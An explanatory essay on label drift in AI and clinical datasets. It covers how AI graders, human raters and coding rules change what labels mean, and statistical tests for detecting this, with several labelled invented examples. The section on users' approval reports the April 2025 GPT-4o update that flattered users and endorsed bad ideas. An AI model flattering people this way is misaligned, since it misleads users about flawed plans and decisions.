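Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade replies. A program puts the user's request, one or more replies and a written principle into a prompt. The grader model returns a score or picks the better reply, and the program stores the result as a label. The prompt may contain one broad question, such as which reply is less harmful, or many narrow ones, as in the rule-based system that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI.

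The labelling rule consists of the written principle, the rest of the prompt, and the grader model, which interprets words like "harmful" according to its training. A grader trained on preference labels from two years ago may therefore interpret a newly written principle by an older standard.

An AI grader may not follow a change in its grading criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 health conversations, each with a reply from one of two language models, Gemma or LLaMA. The researchers had another model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite and left the conversation and reply unchanged. A grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of the cases with Gemma replies and 32.2% of those with LLaMA replies.

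Some of the failures may have come from badly reversed criteria, because a fairly small model wrote them, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Even allowing for this, many verdicts evidently depended on something other than the stated criterion, such as the grader's general impression of the reply. A developer who rewrites a principle may therefore get labels that still largely follow the old one. The revision date would then be misleading, because the labelling rule mostly stayed the same.

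Small changes in wording can unintentionally alter an AI grader's labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make graders more consistent across different wordings of a prompt. A short principle such as "prefer the more helpful reply" is probably more vulnerable to such changes.

### Changes without a visible break

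Human raters' standards can change gradually, but an AI grader's standard usually changes in a single step, when someone replaces the model or edits the prompt. The change can still be hard to notice because the label keeps its name and scale. An outside company that supplies the grader may also update the model without any change to the developer's code.

*Who Drifted* (2026) recreated both kinds of change to test methods for telling whether an AI system or its grader has changed. In one test, the researchers switched the grader to a smaller model with the same prompt, and in another they gave the original model a stricter prompt. Both prompts asked for whole-number scores from 0 to 4, but the stricter one told the grader to "always choose the lower" when undecided between two adjacent scores.

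In an invented example, 40 of 100 answers clearly deserve a 4, 30 clearly deserve a 3, and 30 fall between the two. A grader that splits the uncertain cases evenly gives 55 answers a 4, for an average score of 3.55. If it is instead told to give uncertain cases the lower score, it gives only 40 answers a 4, and the average drops to 3.40. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that the assistant had become worse, even though only the grading instruction changed.

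The change could also distort training. If a developer builds preference labels by comparing old replies scored with the original prompt to new replies scored with the stricter one, the old replies will win too often. Scoring both replies in each pair with the same prompt avoids this problem.

Commercial toxicity scores have changed in this way. Many researchers use Google's Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. Google retrains its model from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore text from the language models in a well-known benchmark. The models' toxicity ranking changed even though their text had not. Anyone who compared a new model's current score with an older model's published score was therefore comparing results from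 two labelling rules.

AI may also be doing part of the labeling without the developer's knowledge. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) looked for signs of AI use in the keystrokes and text of online workers paid to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model.

Writing a summary takes much more effort than choosing between two replies, so the rate of AI use for preference labels could have been lower. The figure also dates from 2023, and AI use has become much more widespread since. But if raters pass their work to a chatbot, the dataset's "human preferences" will partly reflect the chatbot's standards, which may change whenever its maker updates it. The labels could also become more consistent, and a developer might mistake that for better human work.

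### When users' approval becomes the label

An AI system's users can also supply its labels. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off.

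People produce thumbs-ups and paid raters' preference labels in different ways, though both may seem to measure whether a reply was good.

| | Paid rater's preference label | User's thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Someone hired to apply a standard | The person who asked the question |
| What they see | Two or more replies to the same request | Usually one reply |
| Written standard | An instruction sheet | None |
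| Which replies get a label | Those the developer selects | Those that users choose to rate |

A thumbs-up records approval, which is often a good guide to helpfulness, as when a user asks for code and it works. Approval is a less reliable guide when users can't check the answer or would rather not hear it. Suppose someone asks about a business plan that will lose money on every sale. They may give praise a thumbs-up within seconds and give a thumbs-down to a reply that points out the flaw, even though that reply could keep them from losing their savings.

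The effect of adding approval to the reward depends on its weight. In an invented example, the main reward model scores the honest reply 0.5 higher than the flattering one, while a model trained on thumbs ratings scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If approval makes up 20% of the combined score, the honest reply leads by

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24

With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier and even odds at the start, the trained model gives the honest reply about 92% of the time. If approval makes up half of the score, the honest reply scores 0.15 lower than the alternative, and the model gives it about 18% of the time. Both reward models are the same in the two cases.

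Zhang and colleagues cite the GPT-4o episode as an example of training too hard on feedback from a single point in time. OpenAI attributed the problem more to the kind of feedback it added and how much influence that feedback had. More recent thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have solved the problem if users still liked being flattered.

Paid raters can reward flattery too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data that found people were more likely to prefer replies matching a user's views. Replacing thumbs ratings with paid comparisons would therefore not be enough unless the instructions told raters to mark down unwarranted agreement and the raters followed them.

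All of this could have happened without any change in what a thumbs-up click meant, because OpenAI had given approval more influence over what the model learned. As with the health program that used cost as a measure of need, comparing the labels month to month might not have revealed a problem.

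## Statistical signs of a change in meaning, and their limits

Software that monitors a deployed model often tracks only the inputs, because labels arrive late or cost money to collect. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proves that such monitoring can't detect a new labelling rule if the inputs still look the same.

If two periods produce inputs with identical frequencies but use different labelling rules, no test based only on the inputs can identify which rule is in force. If both rules are equally likely beforehand, the best such test is right half the time.

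The proof is short. Take any test that looks at a batch of inputs and answers "old rule" or "new rule", and let α be the probability that it answers "new rule". The same batches turn up equally often under both rules, so α is the same under both. The test is therefore wrong with probability α when the old rule is in force and 1 − α when the new one is. On average, it is wrong with probability

½ · α + ½ · (1 − α) = ½

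A better algorithm or a larger batch may change α, but the sum stays at one half. When the bank in the earlier example lowers its threshold from 5,000 to 3,000, the transactions stay the same, so a program that monitors only transactions cannot detect the change.

The result does not apply to tests that use labels, or to people who read the new rule. Lamaakal and colleagues conclude that a model needs both the revised definition, to describe what changed, and a few newly labeled examples, to help locate the new boundary. The result also assumes that the inputs stay the same, and in hospitals they often don't.

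### A break in the intensive-care records

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro (2025) looked for breaks in 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital dataset. The inputs were each patient's age, sex and ethnic group, and broad categories of diagnosis and procedure codes. The method measures how much the inputs differ between each pair of years, then maps the years so that similar ones lie close together.

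The program had no information about when the coding system changed, but the years still formed two clusters, roughly 2008 to 2013 and 2015 to 2019, with a transition year between them. That matches the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 about as closely as possible, given that the year assigned to an admission can be off by one. Models trained on a single year to predict death in the hospital also did better on other years from the same side of the break. But the data contain only one such break, so we can't tell from this study how well the map would reveal other changes.

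This finding is compatible with the proof because the codes were inputs. The label, death in the hospital, kept its meaning, and its frequency was stable. If the study had predicted diagnosis codes from vital signs, the switch would have changed the labels, and a map of the vital signs might not have shown a break.

### Label frequency

Labels make stronger tests possible. The table again uses the invented hospital that tests 1,000 patients a year for a disease. A model trained on the first year's data predicts the label "ill" for 80% of patients who test positive and 5% of those who test negative.

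| What changes after the first year | "Ill" labels that appear | "Ill" labels the model predicts | Share labeled "ill" after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| Twice as many patients test positive | 350 | 350 | 80% |
| Half as many patients are ill | 100 | 144 | 64% |
| A vaccine halves illness among those who test positive | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| A new rule requires a second sign of illness | 120 | 200 | 40% |

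The simplest check compares how often the label appears in each period. If the shares are p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ patients, the usual statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the share in both periods combined. Chance alone seldom produces a value above 2 or below −2. The fall from 200 labels to 120 gives a value of 4.9. Ellis and colleagues used a more careful version for the ICD-10 switch, since their broken-line model allowed for trends and seasons.

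This check raises a false alarm when the mix of patients changes. Doubling the number of positive tests increases the labels from 200 to 350, even though the coders apply the same rule.

Tracking how often a label is used can also miss a real change in its meaning, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models, then pick the better one, call a tie or mark both as bad. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The share changed little because the models improved while voters became stricter. By the researchers' estimate, an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

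### Calibration in the next period

A calibration test accounts for the mix of inputs. The researcher trains a model on records from the earlier period, holding some out. They apply the model to the later period, group the records by predicted risk, and compare each group's average prediction with its share of positive labels. The same comparison on the held-out records shows how much mismatch to expect when nothing has changed.

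In the table, the extra positive tests no longer cause a false alarm, because the model predicts all 350 labels. A fall in prevalence still causes one, because the model predicts 144 labels and only 100 appear.

The pattern of errors is a clue to the cause. When only prevalence changes, the odds of the label change by the same factor for every input. If half as many patients are ill, the odds fall from 4 to 1.78 after a positive test and from 0.053 to 0.023 after a negative one, a factor of 0.44 in both cases. The vaccine and the new rule instead divide the odds after a positive test by six and leave the odds after a negative test unchanged. A researcher who finds a uniform change should therefore suspect prevalence first, although a new rule could happen to produce the same pattern.

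Calibration tests also rely on the model having been sound to begin with. If it learned little about very old patients, its predictions may be poor when more of them arrive, even if the coders apply the labels as before.

The test can miss changes that offset each other. Suppose a model gives two equally common kinds of chart a risk of 30%. A new rule then raises the labeling rate to 40% for one kind and lowers it to 20% for the other. The overall rate is still 30%, so the model looks calibrated.

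### Matched inputs

The most direct test asks whether cases with the same inputs get the same labels in both periods. If the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, then for every x

P(Y=1 | x, earlier period) = P(Y=1 | x, later period)

With only a few inputs, a researcher can compare the labels between periods for each combination of input values. This would catch the offsetting changes, as long as the inputs distinguish the two kinds of chart. With many inputs, the researcher can train two models on the pooled records and include the period as an input to only one of them. If the labels depend on the other inputs alone, including the period won't improve predictions on new records. In the earlier example, it improved predictions for the borderline charts.

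The comparison works only for inputs that occur in both periods. In the earlier note-template example, no old chart will match a new one until the researcher removes the template from the inputs.

Narrow changes are also easy to miss. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 100 matched charts from each period. If the rule affects 1% of all charts, the researcher needs about 10,000 charts per period to get those 100, and has to examine the affected charts separately.

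Chen and colleagues had enough data for this kind of test, with 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The match between the two years is imperfect because the public records contain no prompts or answers, and people may have started asking harder questions. But the rise persisted when the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it also appeared in the periods between changes to the website.

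New voters don't fully explain it either. Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws. Either way, the label came to cover answers that people would once have accepted.

A matched test can wrongly indicate that a label's meaning has changed when the change was in the meaning of an input. In the MIMIC-IV data, Fernández-Narro found that the relationship between some groups of codes and death changed around the switch to ICD-10. The definition of death had not changed, but the codes no longer described quite the same patients.

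The test can also miss a new labeling rule if the world changes at the same time. Suppose half of the patients with certain inputs are ill and coders label 80% of the ill patients, so 40% of all these patients get the label. Later, 80% are ill but a stricter rule covers only half of the ill patients, so 40% still get the label.

### A measure the rule does not touch

Even if we know that P(Y|X) has changed, we may not know why, since an unrecorded vaccine and a new labelling rule can produce the same inputs and labels. A laboratory value can distinguish the two explanations if it depends on the illness but not on the labelling rule. Suppose the invented hospital also measures a blood marker that is high in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The table covers the 200 patients with a positive test, and we assume that the second sign is unrelated to the marker.

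| | First year | After the vaccine | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "ill" | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| High marker | 148 | 84 | 148 |
| Share labeled "ill" among those with a high marker | 97% | 86% | 49% |

After the vaccine, the marker falls along with the labels, but under the new rule it stays the same and many patients with a high value lose their label. The share in the bottom row also falls somewhat after the vaccine, because a larger share of the remaining high values are false alarms. A researcher should therefore look at both the marker and its relationship to the label.

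The studies of sepsis and kidney failure codes used this approach, comparing codes with blood cultures, antibiotics and creatinine levels. The comparison depends on staff measuring the marker in the same kinds of patients each year, which is why Rhee and colleagues left lactate out of their trend analysis. The laboratory's method must also stay the same, or the researcher must convert the results, as the change in the kidney function formula showed.

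### Sorting alerts by cause

*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes a monitoring program, Drift Sentinel, that would sort alerts by probable cause. For each diagnosis code, the program would keep a profile of the codes that accompany it, the patients who receive it, its trend over time and its variation between institutions. If a profile changed by more than a set amount, the program would classify the change.

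| Type of alert | Suspected cause | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiological | A change in disease or in the patient population | Clinically related codes change together |
| Administrative | A change in coding habits, billing policy or paperwork | Codes in the same billing category change together |
| Terminological | A new version, definition or mapping of the code | The change coincides with a known release date |

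The scheme has not been tested on real records. Stummer states that the paper offers no empirical validation, and its demonstration program runs on artificial codes. The example in which the program correctly traces a rise in a diabetes code to a new billing guideline is invented.

The patterns may not separate the causes cleanly. Clinically related codes often fall in the same billing category. In the United States, new diagnosis codes and new hospital payment rules usually take effect on the same day, October 1. When COVID-19 got its own code during a real epidemic, epidemiological and terminological alerts would both have been correct. Stummer accepts that the program would make mistakes and that people would have to review its alerts. A fair test would use past changes with well-documented causes, such as those of October 2015.

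### Reward models from two periods

A developer can train one reward model on the preference labels from each of two periods, then use both to rank the same pairs of answers. The raters' standard may have changed for the pairs that the models rank differently.

The developer first needs to know how much disagreement to expect by chance. Two models trained on random halves of a single period's labels will also disagree on some pairs. If those two disagree on 15% of pairs, then 17% disagreement between models from different periods is little evidence of a shift, while 30% would be much stronger evidence.

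Prompts and answers also change over time. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe preference data as the product of three distributions:

P(prompt) × P(two answers | prompt) × P(label | prompt and answers)

Two reward models trained on labels from different periods may disagree even if the labelling rule hasn't changed. If the later answers come from a better model, for example, the reward models may disagree because they learned from different material. The developer should therefore train them on similar prompts and answers, and test them on answer pairs that resemble the training data from both periods.

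Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, made this kind of comparison with individual people. In each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, 60 times per session. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models choose between the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. They measured agreement beyond chance:

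(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.70. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. A model based on 60 choices is imprecise, which lowers agreement between any two sessions. Imprecision alone would not make agreement fall with time, so the decline is better evidence of real change than the overall level of agreement is.

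Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably tell a real change of values from noise by looking at choices alone, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were judging kidney patients, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judgments of AI answers.

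Pairwise choices may be more stable than absolute ratings. While "both are bad" votes increased on Chatbot Arena in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That is reassuring for reward models, which usually train on pairwise choices. But the overall share could stay steady while preferences changed in opposite directions, such as toward brevity on simple questions and toward detail on difficult ones.

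Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would look for abrupt changes in preference labels around events such as new instructions, while adjusting for the topic and the AI model that wrote the answers. They want to isolate the effect of strain on raters, so they also adjust for changes in the instructions. Someone studying label meaning would instead mainly compare labels from before and after the instructions changed. Nobody has yet carried out the audit, which would require dates for the labels and preferably an identifier for each rater.

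### Preferences in readable form

A disagreement rate doesn't show what raters began to value, but several methods turn preference data into statements that people can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses language models to propose principles that might explain raters' choices, then tests the principles against the data.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on that method but mostly uses a fixed list of traits, such as more concise or more polite. For each pair of answers, an AI model marks which one shows more of the trait. The researchers then calculate how closely these marks agree with the human choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the score was 0.16 for longer answers and −0.09 for more concise ones.

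The scores also depend on who does the rating. In another dataset, the score for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other raters and 0.38 for an AI grader. A developer who replaced experts with an AI grader would therefore strengthen the reward for length, even if the instructions stayed the same. Two samples of labels from the same type of rater differed by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the method could detect shifts larger than that.

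Movva and colleagues use a program that needs no list of traits. It converts the two answers into numerical representations, takes the difference, and learns to describe it with a few of 32 features. A language model then names each feature, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, apart from the effect of length. On average, the features achieve about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so a comparison based on them could miss part of a change in preferences.

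The method can still find important patterns. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because voters preferred an unsafe reply. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe them.

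These methods seem well suited to comparing periods, but the main published experiments with them do not compare human preferences before and after a change of instructions. Findeis and colleagues compare datasets, types of raters and successive AI models. Movva and colleagues compare seven datasets and find that some preferences reverse. For example, jokes help an answer on Reddit but hurt it in a dataset of paid raters' choices.

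Such a comparison would need the same traits and the same AI grader for both periods, since a new version of the grader could create a false difference. It would also have to allow for chance. With 32 features and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would appear to change even if nothing had.

Readable traits could also help identify the cause of a change, which preference data offer no direct way to test. Suppose new instructions tell raters to mark down padding. If the preference for long answers falls right after the instructions take effect and other preferences stay the same, the instructions are a likely cause. If raters also become less fond of emojis and more tolerant of refusals, the instructions can't easily explain the whole change, and the developer should look for other causes, such as new raters or a different set of prompts.

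## Relabelling the same items under old and new rules

This year's labels usually describe different cases from last year's, so a difference between them may come from the cases. Labeling the same cases under the old and new rules excludes that explanation. If a death certificate gets a different code under each rule, the difference must come from the rule or from whoever applied it, because the death is the same. This makes relabeling the most direct evidence of a shift in label meaning.

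### The deaths of 1996

The United States began coding causes of death under ICD-10 in 1999, 16 years before its hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report results for 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of that year's total. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

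C = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

For septicemia (blood poisoning), the ratio was 21,258 / 17,791, or about 1.19.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 1.19 | It now takes priority over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Pneumonia now counts as a consequence of many more conditions |
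| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts, including "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Deaths moved in and out in similar numbers |

A death certificate can list several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause. If a patient had a stroke and then caught pneumonia, coders often counted the death as pneumonia under ICD-9 but count it as a stroke under ICD-10.

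The pneumonia figures are misleading without the ratio. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the unrounded ratio, 0.6982, gives about 64,144 deaths under the new rule, so the real decline was 0.7%.

A coding rule can change even when the ratio is near 1. Many deaths once coded as pneumonia moved into the cancer category, while other deaths moved out of it, mostly to HIV or tumors of uncertain behavior. A model trained to identify cancer deaths would have learned from a somewhat different group of people, even though the total hardly changed.

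How coders apply the new rule can matter as much as the rule itself. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents was first 0.85, because ICD-10 required the certificate to make clear that the vehicle had a motor. It rose to 0.98 after American officials decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough. An error in the coding software caused part of an apparent fall in tuberculosis deaths. Dual coding measures the rule as people and programs apply it, including their mistakes.

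The 2001 ratios were preliminary. The software had rejected about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, describe a later file of 2,318,212 deaths in which all but 0.9% have both codes. Unlike a ratio alone, this file shows which individual deaths changed category.

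### Old biopsies and later grades

Labels can also shift with experts' habits. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which rates how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. A higher score means a more aggressive cancer. In a 2005 study, the urologist Peter Albertsen and colleagues had old biopsy slides regraded according to later habits. The new grades were higher, and survival within each grade looked better, although the patients and their outcomes were the same.

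In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 200 move from low grade to high grade on the second reading, and 160 of those 200 survive for ten years.

| | Men, first reading | Ten-year survival | Men, second reading | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 600 | 90% | 400 | 95% |
| High grade | 400 | 60% | 600 | 67% |
| All men | 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 | 78% |

The men who move have 80% survival, which is below the average of the low-grade group they leave and above that of the high-grade group they join, so both averages rise. A researcher who compared newly graded patients with the old records could easily credit a treatment for the improvement. In Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen said that researchers who use historical patients for comparison should have the old slides read again because "the yardstick has changed".

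The later pathologists may differ from the original ones as individuals, apart from any change in the profession's habits. This limitation of re-reading mostly did not affect the death certificates. To estimate how much of the difference is personal, researchers would need several readers from each period.

### Building an anchor set for AI feedback

An AI developer can use the same method by keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of requests and replies that raters label again at intervals. Most anchors should be a random sample of ordinary work, so that the developer can draw conclusions about the whole dataset. The developer should also add borderline cases, because a new rule rarely changes the label of a clearly harmless reply. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label text with AI, recommends deliberately including borderline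 items and sampling from different periods.

The developer then has to analyze the extra borderline cases separately or give them less weight. Suppose borderline cases make up half of the anchors but only 5% of ordinary work, and a new guideline raises the share of them labeled harmful by 12 percentage points without affecting other items. The overall share labeled harmful will rise by 6 points in the anchor set but only 0.6 points in ordinary work.

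Raters shouldn't know which items are anchors, since they may take more care over a test, so the developer can hide the anchors a few at a time in the normal queue. The surrounding items matter too. Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, where they labeled uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. Their second batch came mostly from 2026 papers, but they included some examples from 2019 so that the mix would not distort their judgment.

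Easy attention checks can't replace anchors. Mou and colleagues found that workers can pass such checks even when their accuracy falls during a session. A rater who still recognizes an obvious case may have started judging difficult ones by a different standard.

Each label needs a record of the date, the rater, the guideline version and any clarifications raters received in chat. The anchor items must stay the same between rounds. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that adding an item or correcting an existing item's text invalidates comparisons with earlier rounds. It also recommends deciding in advance how much drift is acceptable, which prevents developers from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

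When the guideline changes, the developer can randomly assign raters to the old or new version and have both groups label the anchors in the same week. Fatigue or rising expectations should then affect both groups about equally, so a difference between their labels is good evidence that the instructions had an effect. If the anchors are instead relabelled months later, any difference could also come from other changes in the raters.

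### A worked test

Suppose raters mark 400 anchor replies as harmful or not harmful, then label them again under a revised guideline.

| | Harmful under the new guideline | Not harmful under the new guideline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under the old guideline | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Not harmful under the old guideline | 34 | 226 | 260 |
| Total | 164 | 236 | 400 |

The share marked harmful rises from 35% to 41%. The same net shift comes from the replies that changed label, since 34 moved from no to yes and 10 moved from yes to no:

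(34 − 10) / 400 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points

The next step is to estimate how much this figure could vary by chance. If b replies move from no to yes and c move from yes to no among n anchors, the standard error of the net shift is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(44 − 576/400) / 400 ≈ 0.0163

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.2 points. The net shift is therefore between roughly 2.8 and 9.2 points.

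McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no labels, uses only the 44 replies that changed. If the new guideline had no overall direction, each of these would be equally likely to move either way, like a coin toss. About 22 would become harmful, with a typical deviation of √44 / 2, or 3.3. The actual number is 34, which is 12 above the expected 22 and about 3.6 times the typical deviation. Squaring that gives McNemar's statistic:

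(b − c)² / (b + c) = 24² / 44 ≈ 13.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 13.1 about three times in 10,000.

Labeling the same replies under both guidelines makes the test much more sensitive. If the developer had instead labeled 400 replies under the old guideline and a different 400 under the new one, and again found 35% and 41%, the z statistic for comparing the two shares would be only about 1.75. That is below the usual threshold of 2, so random differences between the two sets of replies could explain the gap.

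Smaller anchor sets may miss a shift of this size. With 100 anchors and the same proportions of changes, the margin grows to about 6.4 points, larger than the shift itself. The calculation also treats each reply as independent. If one rater who labeled 40 of the anchors became stricter, she could account for many of the 34 changes, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

### Changes that cancel out

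Now suppose 22 replies move in each direction. The net shift and McNemar's statistic are both zero, but 44 labels, or 11%, have changed. The new guideline may have made raters stricter about medical advice and more lenient about violent fiction, or the raters may have been inconsistent.

The developer needs to know how often raters change their labels when the guideline stays the same. Suppose raters change 44 of 400 labels (11%) under the new guideline, and 20 of 400 (5%) when they relabel similar replies under the old one. The z statistic for the difference is about 3.1, so ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the extra changes. If they had changed 40 labels under the old guideline, the 44 changes under the new one would be unremarkable.

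This baseline varies widely between tasks. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid 80 repeated items in the work of each of their two annotators. Under the same instructions, one annotator changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%), with roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. But a one-point change could reverse a label if a developer later converted the scores to yes-or-no labels.

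In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators kept on average only 65% of the original labels for each technique. Labels for the technique "liking" fell by 25%, while those for "labeling" rose by 46%.

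The definitions did not change during the study. If a new guideline had been introduced between the two rounds, a developer without a comparison group might have blamed it for all of these changes. Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent, and AI models trained on the later labels did perform slightly better. However, the test labels were also made after the first round, and by then annotators had attended a session to clear up misunderstandings. The later labels may have matched the test labels better for that reason, whether or not they were more accurate.

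### Anchors for AI graders

Relabelling is easier with an AI grader because a program can run it on the same replies repeatedly, a task that would bore human graders. *Who Drifted* tests a system in which the grader regularly rescores a set of anchor replies whose human labels are fixed. If a chatbot gets worse, its new replies may earn lower scores, but the anchor replies stay the same. A change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels on the anchors therefore suggests that the grader has changed.

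The experiments used existing ratings of assistant replies and of summaries. When the researchers switched the grader to another model version, average scores moved by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 ordinary items, the system detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, it detected it in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries.

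*Who Drifted* describes comparing an AI grader with human labels as common practice in industry, which is some public evidence that developers use this kind of check. It criticizes the usual method of repeating a statistical test with a 5% threshold after every new observation. In its experiments on assistant replies, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

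The same problem can affect tests on human raters. A developer who ran 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. Dividing the 5% among the 12 tests raises the cutoff for McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 8.2. The statistic in the example, 13.1, is still above this cutoff.

OpenAI selected human raters for InstructGPT by how well they agreed with its researchers, but that check covers only one point in time. Having the raters label the same items again after each guideline revision would also have shown whether the standard had changed.

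### Memory, turnover and lost rules

Raters may remember an item and repeat their first answer, which would hide a real shift. Leaving a longer gap between rounds helps prevent this, as does reversing the order when raters compare two replies. But *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeat labeling takes time and money. It also cites a warning that people may become careless or relax their standards when tired, and extra work makes both more likely.

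Some parts of a label are more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was similar in both rounds but started one step apart. Comparing the labels segment by segment would show many changes but not that pattern, so developers should also read the anchors whose labels changed.

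The original raters may have left by the time items are relabelled, and their replacements may judge the same items differently. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones for the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If the new annotator alone had relabelled old items under a revised guideline, the team could have attributed the difference between raters to the revision. New raters should therefore label some anchors under the old guideline as well. Developers who use AI graders may need to keep the old model available for the same reason.

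Sometimes nobody has a usable record of the old rule. *PrionNER* recorded examples of how its guideline had changed but did not keep each annotator's early labels separately, so it could not formally compare them. A developer who has old labels but no old guideline can still have current raters relabel those items. This shows how far current labels differ from the old ones, but not whether the difference came from a written instruction, an unwritten habit or the people involved.

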